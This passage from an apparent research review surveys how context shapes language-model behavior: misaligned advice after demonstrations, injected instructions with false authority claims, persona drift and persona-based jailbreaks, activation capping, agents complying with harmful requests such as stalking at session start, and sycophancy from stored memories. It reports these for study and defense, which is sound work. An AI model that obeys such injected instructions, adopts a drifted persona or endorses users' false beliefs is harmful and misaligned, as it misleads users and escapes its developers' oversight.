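| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction about equally often for both kinds of message. Grok followed it for its apparent past answers but almost never for tool results. Grok's difference was large: 34 points in finance and 17 in sports. However, it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Those tests had only seven groups of related questions.

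The neutral columns matter more for ordinary use. With the harmful answers in the model's own conversation history and no instruction to continue, under 5% of answers to the 35 new questions were misaligned, compared with 53% to 68% of Gemini's answers to the same questions after demonstrations. A real history of bad answers evidently leads a model to continue the pattern much less often than a block of examples with an empty slot at the end, though the wording of the final message may explain part of the difference. The history had only eight turns, which is too few to show what happens when a long conversation gradually moves a model away from its usual character.

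The misalignment rates measured after an instruction to continue are probably too low. In a second check, a human rater reviewed 80 answers from the later experiments, including some chosen because they were hard to judge. The rater agreed with the model judge on all 14 answers it had called misaligned and found 20 more that it had missed. The sample included 11 Gemini answers given after an instruction to continue. The rater judged all 11 misaligned, but the model judge had flagged only two. None of the sampled answers from the neutral conditions was misaligned.

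### Retrieved documents and a warning in the system prompt

Search results are a common way for harmful text to enter a context by accident. Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and retrieved eight for each query. Harmful documents made up 26% of the results for finance and 46% for sports. When Gemini used the results as evidence for a question on the same topic, 1.0% of its finance answers and 2.6% of its sports answers were unsafe. When it was told to follow the behavior in the documents, the unsafe rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5%.

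Those answers concern the topic of the documents, so they don't show a behavior spreading. On the 64 broader questions, the model with finance documents gave only 7 misaligned answers out of 256 with the instruction and none without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With sports documents and the instruction, 11 of the 22 scored answers were misaligned, but 22 answers are too few for a reliable rate. Mixing in safe documents may have weakened the pattern the model had to continue.

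The researchers also tested a defense against user messages that told Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, some of which falsely claimed special authority. They added a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence and left the user messages unchanged. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to zero in all four tests, with 105 answers in each. In a separate check, Gemini could still extract a code that appeared only in the untrusted text, so it hadn't ignored the text.

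This is a strong result for a one-message defense. But the label marking the text as untrusted was in a system message, which models prioritize over user messages, so the test can't show whether the same label would work in a less privileged place. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the defense might write a more effective attack.

### Models that resist

Most of this evidence comes from one susceptible model. With financial demonstrations, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%, although Kimi reached 6.2% with false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers. But Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per model in each condition for these three, and zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, close to Grok's. The open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or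 became incoherent, and showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents, even with 128 examples.

The Bayesian account offers at least two possible reasons for resistance. Training might have given the reckless character such low starting odds that the model would need far more examples to adopt it. Alternatively, each example might count for less because the model treats text in a prompt as weak evidence about how it should behave. Varying the number of examples could help distinguish these explanations, since low starting odds delay the tipping point, while weak evidence also makes the behavior increase more gradually.

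Gemini's response to more examples fits neither version. With financial demonstrations, its rate was 40.6% after two examples, 39.7% after eight, 27.4% after 16 and 7.8% after 64. If the model were choosing only between acting as an ordinary assistant and acting as a reckless adviser, more reckless examples could only make it more likely to act as the adviser. Liu and colleagues note that refusals increased in longer contexts, so a long run of bad advice may lead the model to refuse the prompt. But they used only one set of examples for this test, so they cannot separate the effect of the number of examples from the effects of their content or length.

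Experiments on the internal activations of gpt-oss-20B have not settled the matter either. The researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked the combination of harmful content and an invitation to continue. Pushing the activations along that direction did not increase misaligned answers. Pushing them the opposite way lowered the share of misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but this effect was no clearer than that of random directions.

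A model's resistance to one kind of example is also weak evidence that it will resist others. In the experiments by Berczi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 kept a much higher alignment score than Llama after the facts about Hitler. But GPT-4.1 took on the evil version of the killer robot from *The Terminator* 44% of the time after a single example based on that character, while Llama reached about 30% after 32 examples. A developer who finds that examples of reckless financial advice don't affect a model would still need to test it with examples based on characters.

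## Persona drift in long conversations

Examples of bad behavior in a single prompt can change a model's character, but so can a long conversation without any such examples, sometimes just because of the subjects the user raises.

A model trained only to predict text can continue the words of almost any character. Developers then train it to respond as one character, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. This is the model's default persona, the one it presents unless asked for another. Persona drift is movement away from that default during a conversation. Researchers can measure it in the model's behavior, by asking test questions at several points in a conversation and scoring the answers. They can also measure it in the model's activations, by comparing its internal state with its usual state as the assistant.

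### Drift from a system prompt

Early work on persona drift studied how models depart from a role or rule in the system prompt, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) still uses the term in that sense. Li, Liu and colleagues (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, 2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a program to check whether the new answer was in French.

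Across 200 conversations, LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its own system prompt within eight rounds. It also began to follow its conversation partner's prompt, which it had never seen. The suspected cause is that the model's attention to its system prompt fades. In one attention head of a smaller LLaMA-2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply between turns.

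Fading attention can't directly explain drift from the default persona. That persona comes from training and is present even without a system prompt, so the context may contain no description of it for the model to attend to.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They computed a direction for each model as follows:

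1. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and five system prompts for each.
2. Under each system prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. It also answered the questions as itself.
3. A second model picked out the responses that fully played the role.
4. For each role, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of those responses.
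5. They subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the default assistant.

In symbols, with $R$ roles, the Assistant Axis is

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

A response's position on the axis is its projection $\langle h, v\rangle$, which is high when the activations resemble those of the default assistant and low when they resemble those produced during role-play.

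The researchers pushed activations along the axis to check that it affects behavior. Pushing toward the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with persona-based jailbreaks, which ask a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Pushing away from it made them take on new identities. When Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen", but after a push in this direction it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

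### Which subjects cause drift

Lu and colleagues then measured the models' positions during conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject they invented five users with 20 topics each, and a more capable model played the user. This gave 100 conversations per subject, each with up to 15 turns. The model under study had no system prompt.

All three models stayed close to their default persona during coding and writing, but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near its default persona. Models drifted when a user confided something painful, asked for writing in a particular voice, or pressed them to describe their own experience.

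Persona drift can come with harmful answers. In one conversation, a user grew convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen, by then far from its default persona, replied that the user was not losing touch with reality. This answer would be harmful whether or not it counts as spillover, but clearing the old conversation would help only if the earlier turns were causing the problem.

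### The latest message and the earlier conversation

To find out what determines a model's position, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance (R²) in the position of the next reply, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

Two simple models show why this counts against a strong lingering effect. Let $p_t$ be the position of reply $t$ and $m_t$ the message before it. If only the latest message matters, then

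$$p_t = f(m_t), \qquad p_t - p_{t-1} = f(m_t) - f(m_{t-1})$$

The change depends on two messages, so the latest one alone predicts it poorly, especially when a user's messages are all similar. If each message instead pushed the model further from where it already was, then

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + g(m_t)$$

and the latest message would predict the change better than the position. The results fit the first model.

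However, the regression could attribute an effect of the whole conversation to the latest message. The twelfth message in a discussion of AI consciousness usually resembles the eleven before it, and the user wrote it in response to what the model had said. The relative influence of the latest message and the earlier conversation may also vary between models. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that strong emotion from a user could put two small models into an immersed, theatrical mode that nobody had requested. Gemma entered it at once, while Llama drifted into it over several turns.

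Another experiment by Lu and colleagues is a better test because it changed the subject between turns. The model first answered a harmless question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful request, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The experiment combined the roles with 10 first questions and 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The kind of role also mattered, since the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel at a similar distance from the default.

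This is the study's most direct test of spillover, but the system prompt that assigned the role stayed in place. A model told to be a demon may still be following that instruction in the second turn. Distinguishing spillover from instruction-following would require explicitly ending the role before making the harmful request.

In one case study, a user's first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen then answered several unethical questions. After the user asked for ordinary explanations about investing, Qwen's position returned to the default range. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused to help obtain a fake passport, so the ordinary requests had weakened the role's effect without removing it.

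### Spillover or a fitting response

Some movement on the axis is appropriate when the subject changes, because a model should discuss grief in a different tone from a software bug. Spillover would show up as changed answers to unrelated questions.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B for such changes by placing a ready-made conversation in its context and then asking it yes-or-no questions. The table shows the share of its answers that matched the researchers' answer key.

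| Questions | No conversation | After talk about AI consciousness | After talk about chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Most of the change was limited to the subject of the conversation. Only the 4-point drop on general facts looks like spillover. The changed answers about consciousness and chakras may be wrong, but the conversation was about those subjects, so giving them is closer to continuing a role. In support of this, the model's internal representation of which answers were true changed much less after science fiction clearly presented as a story.

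Similar questions can also make a behavior seem to persist. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied refusals, false answers and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For refusals, their measure is

$$T = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{refused before}) + P(\text{comply} \mid \text{complied before})$$

which equals 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. On one set of requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and complied 67% of the time after complying, so $T$ was 1.57. The average over all three behaviors was 1.31.

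But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and two similar requests may both deserve a refusal. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. They also compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same question after different histories. The resulting probabilities give a $T$ of 1.17 and 1.05 on the two sets of refusal questions, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 for the three models in the main experiment. The previous turn still had some effect, but much of the original figure probably came from the similarity of the questions.

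### Personal questions after coding sessions

Coding conversations stayed near the default on the Assistant Axis, but they can still change how a model answers unrelated questions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested this with real coding-agent sessions. They copied the context at some point in a session, told the model to set the coding task aside, and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. The control replaced the session with meaningless filler with the same number of characters and turns. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an AI assistant.

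In the main experiment, which used one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models showed a gap of at least 0.3 points between their scores after the session and after filler. After filler, for example, one model said it had no preferences, but after the session it chose Python. The session did not affect answers to plain factual questions, such as 7 times 8, in 21 of the 22 models tested.

This effect is spillover, since the question was unrelated to the session and the control matched the session's length. Across 57 sessions, the effect was already present at the first point measured and declined slightly afterwards, so it did not build up slowly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had almost the same effect, so the details of the work mattered little.

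The size of the effect is uncertain. Averaged over the 57 sessions, the gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.17 points according to the main judge, but five different judges gave values from −0.12 to 0.17. The gap also varied widely between models in tests from September 2026. It was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

Naming a favorite language is harmless, but the same contexts also affected the format of answers. When the researchers asked four older Claude models for one shell command and nothing else, the typical answer was about two to eight times as long after the main session as after filler. The extra text could break a program that runs the output directly. Newer models often handled such strict formats well.

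A short reminder inserted before the question raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. However, the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is nearly the answer the judge was looking for. Exchanges in the same format about unit conversions or note headings, with no mention of the persona, raised the score to 2.00 and 1.90 respectively, so part of the benefit came from having any brief, orderly exchange before the question.

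### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift inside the model. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed projection of $h$ onto $v$. Suppose $\tau$ is 5. If the projection is 2, the smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Capping acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant, unlike a constant push toward it.

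The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large collection of default and role-played responses, which was close to the default assistant's average position. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap cut the rate of harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

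The jailbreaks originally worked between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% cut, roughly 26% to 35% would still produce harmful answers. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing many settings on the same kinds of test, so the result may be weaker on new ones. None of the four tests measured fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its default persona.

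The evidence on slow drift comes from a handful of case studies, since the jailbreak test doesn't measure it. When the researchers replayed the conversation about Qwen's consciousness with capping, Qwen stopped endorsing the user's beliefs. In another replay, Llama recognized signs of suicidal distress that it had missed without capping. The replays reused the user's original messages, so they don't show how a real person would have reacted to the better answers.

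The axis may also change meaning during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations in the same direction could have opposite effects on its behavior at different points in a conversation. They studied different directions, and capping did work late in the case studies. But Lu and colleagues computed the axis from answers to single questions, so a developer would still need to test a cap on long conversations.

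### Attractor states

An attractor state is a pattern of behavior that conversations settle into regardless of topic. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looked for such patterns in conversations between two models, with no human to change the subject. The models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. The researchers converted every response into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic.

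Conversations between copies of the same model started out alike but ended in a way characteristic of that model. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did. The same drift occurred when the researchers removed the instructions to take opposing sides.

With different partners, models usually moved toward each other. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the endpoints that models $A$ and $B$ reach with their own copies, and $m_A$ the endpoint that $A$ reaches when talking to $B$. The pull on $A$ is

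$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

This measure is 0 if $A$ does not move toward $B$'s usual endpoint and 1 if it moves the whole distance in that direction. It averaged 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation, so the movement reflected a visible change in style. But the models also moved considerably in other directions, so they did not simply blend their two styles.

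A debater has to take account of what its opponent says but doesn't have to copy the opponent's style, so the change in style is a better candidate for spillover than a change in opinion. Ko and Geiping also cite the most famous attractor state, which Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". Anthropic reported that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. This state is harder to classify because the conversations had no task that the earlier turns could disrupt. Comparing the model's answers to an unrelated coding problem at the end of such a conversation and in a fresh context would show whether the state affects anything else.

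## Earlier tasks and stored memories

Text from a finished task can change how a model handles a new request, and so can facts about the user that an assistant stores between sessions, though the change is not always for the worse.

### Switching tasks in one conversation

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, studied a simple case with four models that are now old. Each conversation began with six completed examples of one task, all with correct answers, and ended with a question from a different task. Ideally, a model would answer that question as if it had come alone. The researchers measured how far a model departs from this ideal with

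$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}\right]$$

where $u$ is the new request, $h$ is the earlier conversation, and $r^*$ is the response the model finds most probable without $h$. If $\tau$ is zero, the earlier task makes no difference on average. When Mistral-7B moved from summarizing text to abstract algebra, $\tau$ was 3.13, so its original response typically became about 23 times less likely.

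The table shows how algebra accuracy changed, as a percentage of each model's accuracy with no earlier conversation.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing text | −10.4 ± 11.3 | −7.6 ± 4.5 | −19.3 ± 1.2 | −22.6 ± 7.3 |
| Rating film reviews | +1.8 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.1 | −13.1 ± 4.6 | +12.2 ± 5.6 |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1 ± 11.9 | −7.6 ± 2.7 | −12.3 ± 4.4 | −8.5 ± 6.0 |
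| More algebra | +16.2 ± 5.5 | +0.3 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 14.9 | +32.9 ± 12.1 |

Most switches to algebra lowered accuracy, but rating film reviews first raised Mistral's accuracy, and some of GPT-3.5's losses were smaller than their margin of error. An unrelated earlier task had much less effect when the final task was to rate a film review, usually changing accuracy by less than 2%.

Gupta and colleagues could not explain why some task switches cause harm and others don't. The typical length of the earlier answers did not predict the harm, and the difference between the two tasks, as ranked by language models, predicted it only weakly. A high $\tau$ is not a reliable sign of harm either. Llama's highest value, 31.5, came after more algebra, when its average accuracy barely changed. Because $\tau$ is based on the probability of one exact response, it can rise when a model gives the same answer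 in different words.

Later multi-turn tests use stronger models and show changes that do not appear in average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that a conversation about 20 other questions changed some individual answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and *Reasoning Shift* found that models reason less after earlier turns. An earlier task can also change whether an agent agrees to do something harmful.

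### The cold-start safety gap

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) found that agents were more likely to carry out a harmful request at the start of a session than after some ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 16 simulated environments, such as a bank account, an email inbox and a web browser, each with three to eight tools. Each environment has five scenarios with five harmful requests each, for a total of 400 requests. In the browser, for example, an ordinary task is to look up reviews of a phone, and a harmful request is to find tools for stalking someone.

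Before each harmful request, the agent completed 0 to 20 ordinary tasks that used the same tools and had no safety-related content. It actually ran these tasks, calling tools and receiving results. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from the full record whether the agent had done, or intended to do, anything harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely.

| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 | 5 | 20 | Gain |
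|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 57.8 | +52.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 61.9 | +38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 72.5 | +28.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 79.1 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 67.4 | +14.3 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 75.0 | +13.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 | +8.9 |

Much of the wide variation in the gains comes from the models' different starting points. The rate of unsafe responses roughly halved in five of the seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell from 94.3% to 42.2%, and Gemma 4 26B, where it fell from 17.1% to 8.2%. In the other two, it fell by about a third.

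This spillover makes the agent safer. Looking up phone reviews has no bearing on whether an agent should help a stalker, so the right response is the same with or without the earlier work. The effect also appeared on two other sets of harmful tasks when the researchers put suitable ordinary tasks before them. After 20 ordinary tasks, average safety rose by 23 points on AgentHarm, whose requests are openly harmful, and by 8 points on Agent-SafetyBench, where the harm is often less obvious.

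### Which part of the history matters

To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced the user's requests, the agent's replies or both in the earlier conversation with unrelated random text, or left them blank. They also tried replacing the replies with a short agreeable sentence such as "Sure, I can help." The table shows the percentage of safe responses after 20 such exchanges, for four of the models and averaged over all seven.

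| Earlier conversation | Average | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 23.6 | 44.1 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Real requests, real replies | 72.2 | 61.9 | 72.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 |
| Real requests, agreeable replies | 81.3 | 85.8 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 72.1 |
| Real requests, random replies | 84.5 | 79.7 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 |
| Real requests, empty replies | 71.4 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 77.7 | 59.9 |
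| Random requests, real replies | 63.6 | 26.2 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| Empty requests, real replies | 61.9 | 48.9 | 56.7 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| Both random | 62.1 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 | 77.2 |
| Both empty | 53.9 | 56.7 | 36.1 | 49.8 | 65.3 |

Compared with a history of empty turns, real requests alone added 17 points on average and real replies alone added 8. Sun and colleagues conclude that the ordinary requests account for most of the improvement in safety. This holds on average but not for every model, since Qwen3.5-9B was safest when the whole history was random text. A history of only random or only empty turns made both Qwen3 models less safe than no history at all, which contradicts their other conclusion that any earlier context improves safety.

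The high safety scores after agreeable or random replies should be interpreted cautiously, because these histories also made agents worse at their tasks. On API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 78.9% to 50.4% after 20 agreeable replies. The researchers attribute such losses to the model copying the pattern of answering in plain text without calling tools. An agent that doesn't call its tools can't do much harm with them, so the high safety scores may partly reflect reduced tool use.

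Genuine earlier tasks did not lower the agents' average tool-use scores. After 20 such tasks, the averages rose by 0.1 points on a test of multi-step tool use and by 0.6 points on API-Bank, though individual models lost up to about 3 points or gained up to about 8. The agents still used their tools well, so inaction can't explain why they became safer.

Sun and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations at the first token of the response to each harmful request. They reduced these activations to two dimensions and found that a straight line separated safe responses from unsafe ones with over 90% accuracy. As the number of earlier tasks grew, the activations for the same requests moved across the line to the safe side. This shows that the outcome is largely determined before the model writes its answer, but it doesn't identify the cause. Because the line predicts safe responses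 accurately, more activations will fall on its safe side whenever more responses are safe, whatever the reason. A stronger test would be to push the activations across the line and check whether behavior changes, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis.

The researchers propose that ordinary tasks gradually activate a more cautious "agent persona". The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a harmful request stands out more after a run of normal requests for the same tools. Testing with earlier tasks that use different tools would help distinguish the two explanations.

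### Safety tests in an empty session

Benchmarks for agent safety usually present each harmful request as the first message of a new session. These seven models were least safe at that point, and such a test gives little information about how they behave later in the session. Two models can also swap rank after earlier tasks. Qwen3.5-9B was 9 points safer than Qwen3-4B with no earlier tasks but 5 points less safe after 20.

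A test in a long session would instead overstate the agent's caution, because an attacker who can open a new session will find the agent less cautious. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend that developers have an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks, and keep them in the context, before users interact with it. Ten tasks gave each model at least about three-quarters of its full gain.

The strongest models may not behave the same way. The largest model in the study has 70 billion parameters, and the researchers left out commercial models because of their cost, because their activations weren't accessible, and because external filters would have blocked many of the requests. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request also has little room to improve.

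Safety training can also remove the gap or reverse it. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples that included refusals of harmful requests. The retrained model handled 91.4% of harmful requests safely with no earlier tasks but only 86.2% after 20, whereas the same kind of history had made the original model safer. Its score on multi-step tool use had also fallen from 64% to 17%, so the ordinary tasks may simply have made it more willing to use tools again. A system prompt telling the agent to refuse harmful requests nearly eliminated Qwen3.5-9B's gap, with 78.6% safe at the start and 78.8% after 20 tasks, but Llama-3.1-8B still went from 14.8% to 87.4%. A developer using a newer model would need to test it at several points in a session to know whether earlier tasks make it safer, less safe or neither.

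### Memories from another part of life

Assistants with long-term memory often put a list of facts about the user into the system prompt of every new conversation. *PersistBench* tests what happens when those facts have no place in the answer. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave 18 models a list of 4 to 16 invented memories followed by a question, in three kinds of case:

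- Cross-domain leakage (200 cases): a memory from one area of life might distort an answer about another. A note about a dispute with a landlord, for instance, should not shape advice about a medical test.
- Sycophancy (200 cases): the user asks a neutral question, and the memories include a belief or a self-image that the model might wrongly endorse.
- Beneficial memory (100 cases): a good answer has to use the memories. This control catches models that avoid leakage only by ignoring everything in memory.

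A judge model scored each answer to the first two kinds of case from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Each model answered these cases three times and beneficial cases once. A case answered three times counted as failed if any of the answers failed. The table shows the failure rates in percent for one answer and for three, for some of the models, and the median for all 18.

| Model | Leakage: one answer | Any of three | Sycophancy: one answer | Any of three | Failure to use a helpful memory |
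|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 18.0 | 76.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 7.0 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5 | 59.5 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4 | 55.0 | 86.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 76.0 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 12.0 |
| Median of 18 | 28 | 53 | 87 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

The headline results are the medians of 53% for leakage and about 97% for sycophancy. Scoring by the worst of three answers nearly doubles the leakage figure. If a model fails on each answer independently with probability $p$, it fails at least once in three with probability

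$$1-(1-p)^3$$

Llama 4 Maverick failed 32% of the leakage cases when it answered each case once. If its failures were independent, it would fail 69% of the cases at least once in three answers. The actual figure was 59%, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same cases. The worst of three answers is a reasonable measure of risk when one bad answer could do serious harm, but a user who asks once faces the single-answer rate.

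GPT-4o leaked little, but it also failed to make full use of a helpful memory in over half of the control cases. Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence that a model can tell helpful memories from irrelevant ones, since it leaked on 6.5% of single answers and missed a helpful memory only 2% of the time. It still endorsed users' stored beliefs in three-quarters of its answers to the sycophancy cases.

### Cases chosen because they fail

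These rates come from deliberately hard cases, so they don't measure how often memory spoils an ordinary answer. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a candidate, three models answered it, and a judge scored how badly they failed. The search then produced variations on the candidates that had caused the worst failures. For leakage, it generated 875 candidates, of which 251 remained after tests on three further models and the removal of near-duplicates. Human reviewers then discarded those that seemed unnatural. Across five models the researchers checked, the filtering raised the average leakage rate by 15 points.

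An experiment that paired each question with the memories from another, randomly chosen case is a better guide to everyday leakage. On a sample of 50 cases, leakage fell to between 2% and 20%, depending on the model, and sycophancy fell to between 6% and 42%. Most unrelated memories evidently do little harm. Problems arise when memories share a theme or phrase with the question, or when the question is about someone else and the model wrongly applies the user's traits to that person.

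The judge also inflates the leakage rates somewhat. In a check of 52 answers, a human agreed with 68% of the leakage failures it flagged, though it missed 15% of the failures the human found. The judge was more reliable on sycophancy, where the human agreed with 83% of the failures it flagged. However, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average with memory switched off, so memory doesn't account for all of those failures.

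The number of turns seems to matter less than the memories themselves. When the researchers added several turns about an unrelated subject before the test question, failure rates on that question changed little.

Filtering memories by their similarity to the question reduces leakage but also removes useful information. With a strict threshold, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. When another model chose the memories, leakage fell only to 31%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, since a stored belief about a question's subject looks relevant to the question.

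### When old notes crowd out a new one

When a system retrieves only a few notes, an irrelevant note can also take the place of the one the agent needs. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, tested this with 50 travel-planning scenarios in which the user had changed a preference and the agent had to follow the new one. The agent could retrieve three notes, and it succeeded 84% of the time before the researchers added any others. They then added eight notes of different kinds and compared searching by matching words with searching by comparing embeddings, which represent meaning.

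| Eight added notes | Word matching | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the decision | 82% | 66% |
| Repeats of the old preference | 50% | 38% |
| Conflicting notes on the same preference | 34% | 40% |

Unrelated notes had almost no effect when the search used word matching, but they lowered performance by 18 points when it used embeddings, which returned the right note only 82% of the time. By the definitions used here, much of that drop is retrieval failure, not spillover, because the agent never saw the information it needed. Outdated notes did far more damage than unrelated ones under both methods, and a relevance filter would keep them because they closely resemble the current preference.

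### Notes that agents write themselves

*PersistBench* supplies the model's memories. Some personal agents also decide what to write down, and a note can turn a passing remark into a standing instruction. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In a first chat, the user makes a dubious claim, for example that it is never right to discard belongings and that a cluttered room calls for "Sentimental Archiving". The software then erases the conversation but keeps any notes, and the user asks three neutral questions in a new chat. In the archiving example, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent tells the clients to catalog everything.

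The main measure averages four kinds of failure, including siding with the claim and treating it as fact. It was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the saved note, because an agent that accepts a claim is probably more likely both to save it and to repeat the same view later. Comparing runs of the same task gives a fairer estimate, a gap of 28.4 points. Half of the tasks come from *PersistBench*, which selected hard cases.

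The spillover is clearest when the new questions concern a different area of life from the claim. The failure rate on these tasks was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one. Agents also changed claims when saving them. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a fact or a procedure. In 25.0%, it left out that the claim came from the user. The agent can't correct these changes in a later session because it no longer has the original conversation.

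Newer models fail much less often. Under Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But the latest models from four developers still failed much more often after saving a claim (40.8%) than when they hadn't saved one (16.8%).

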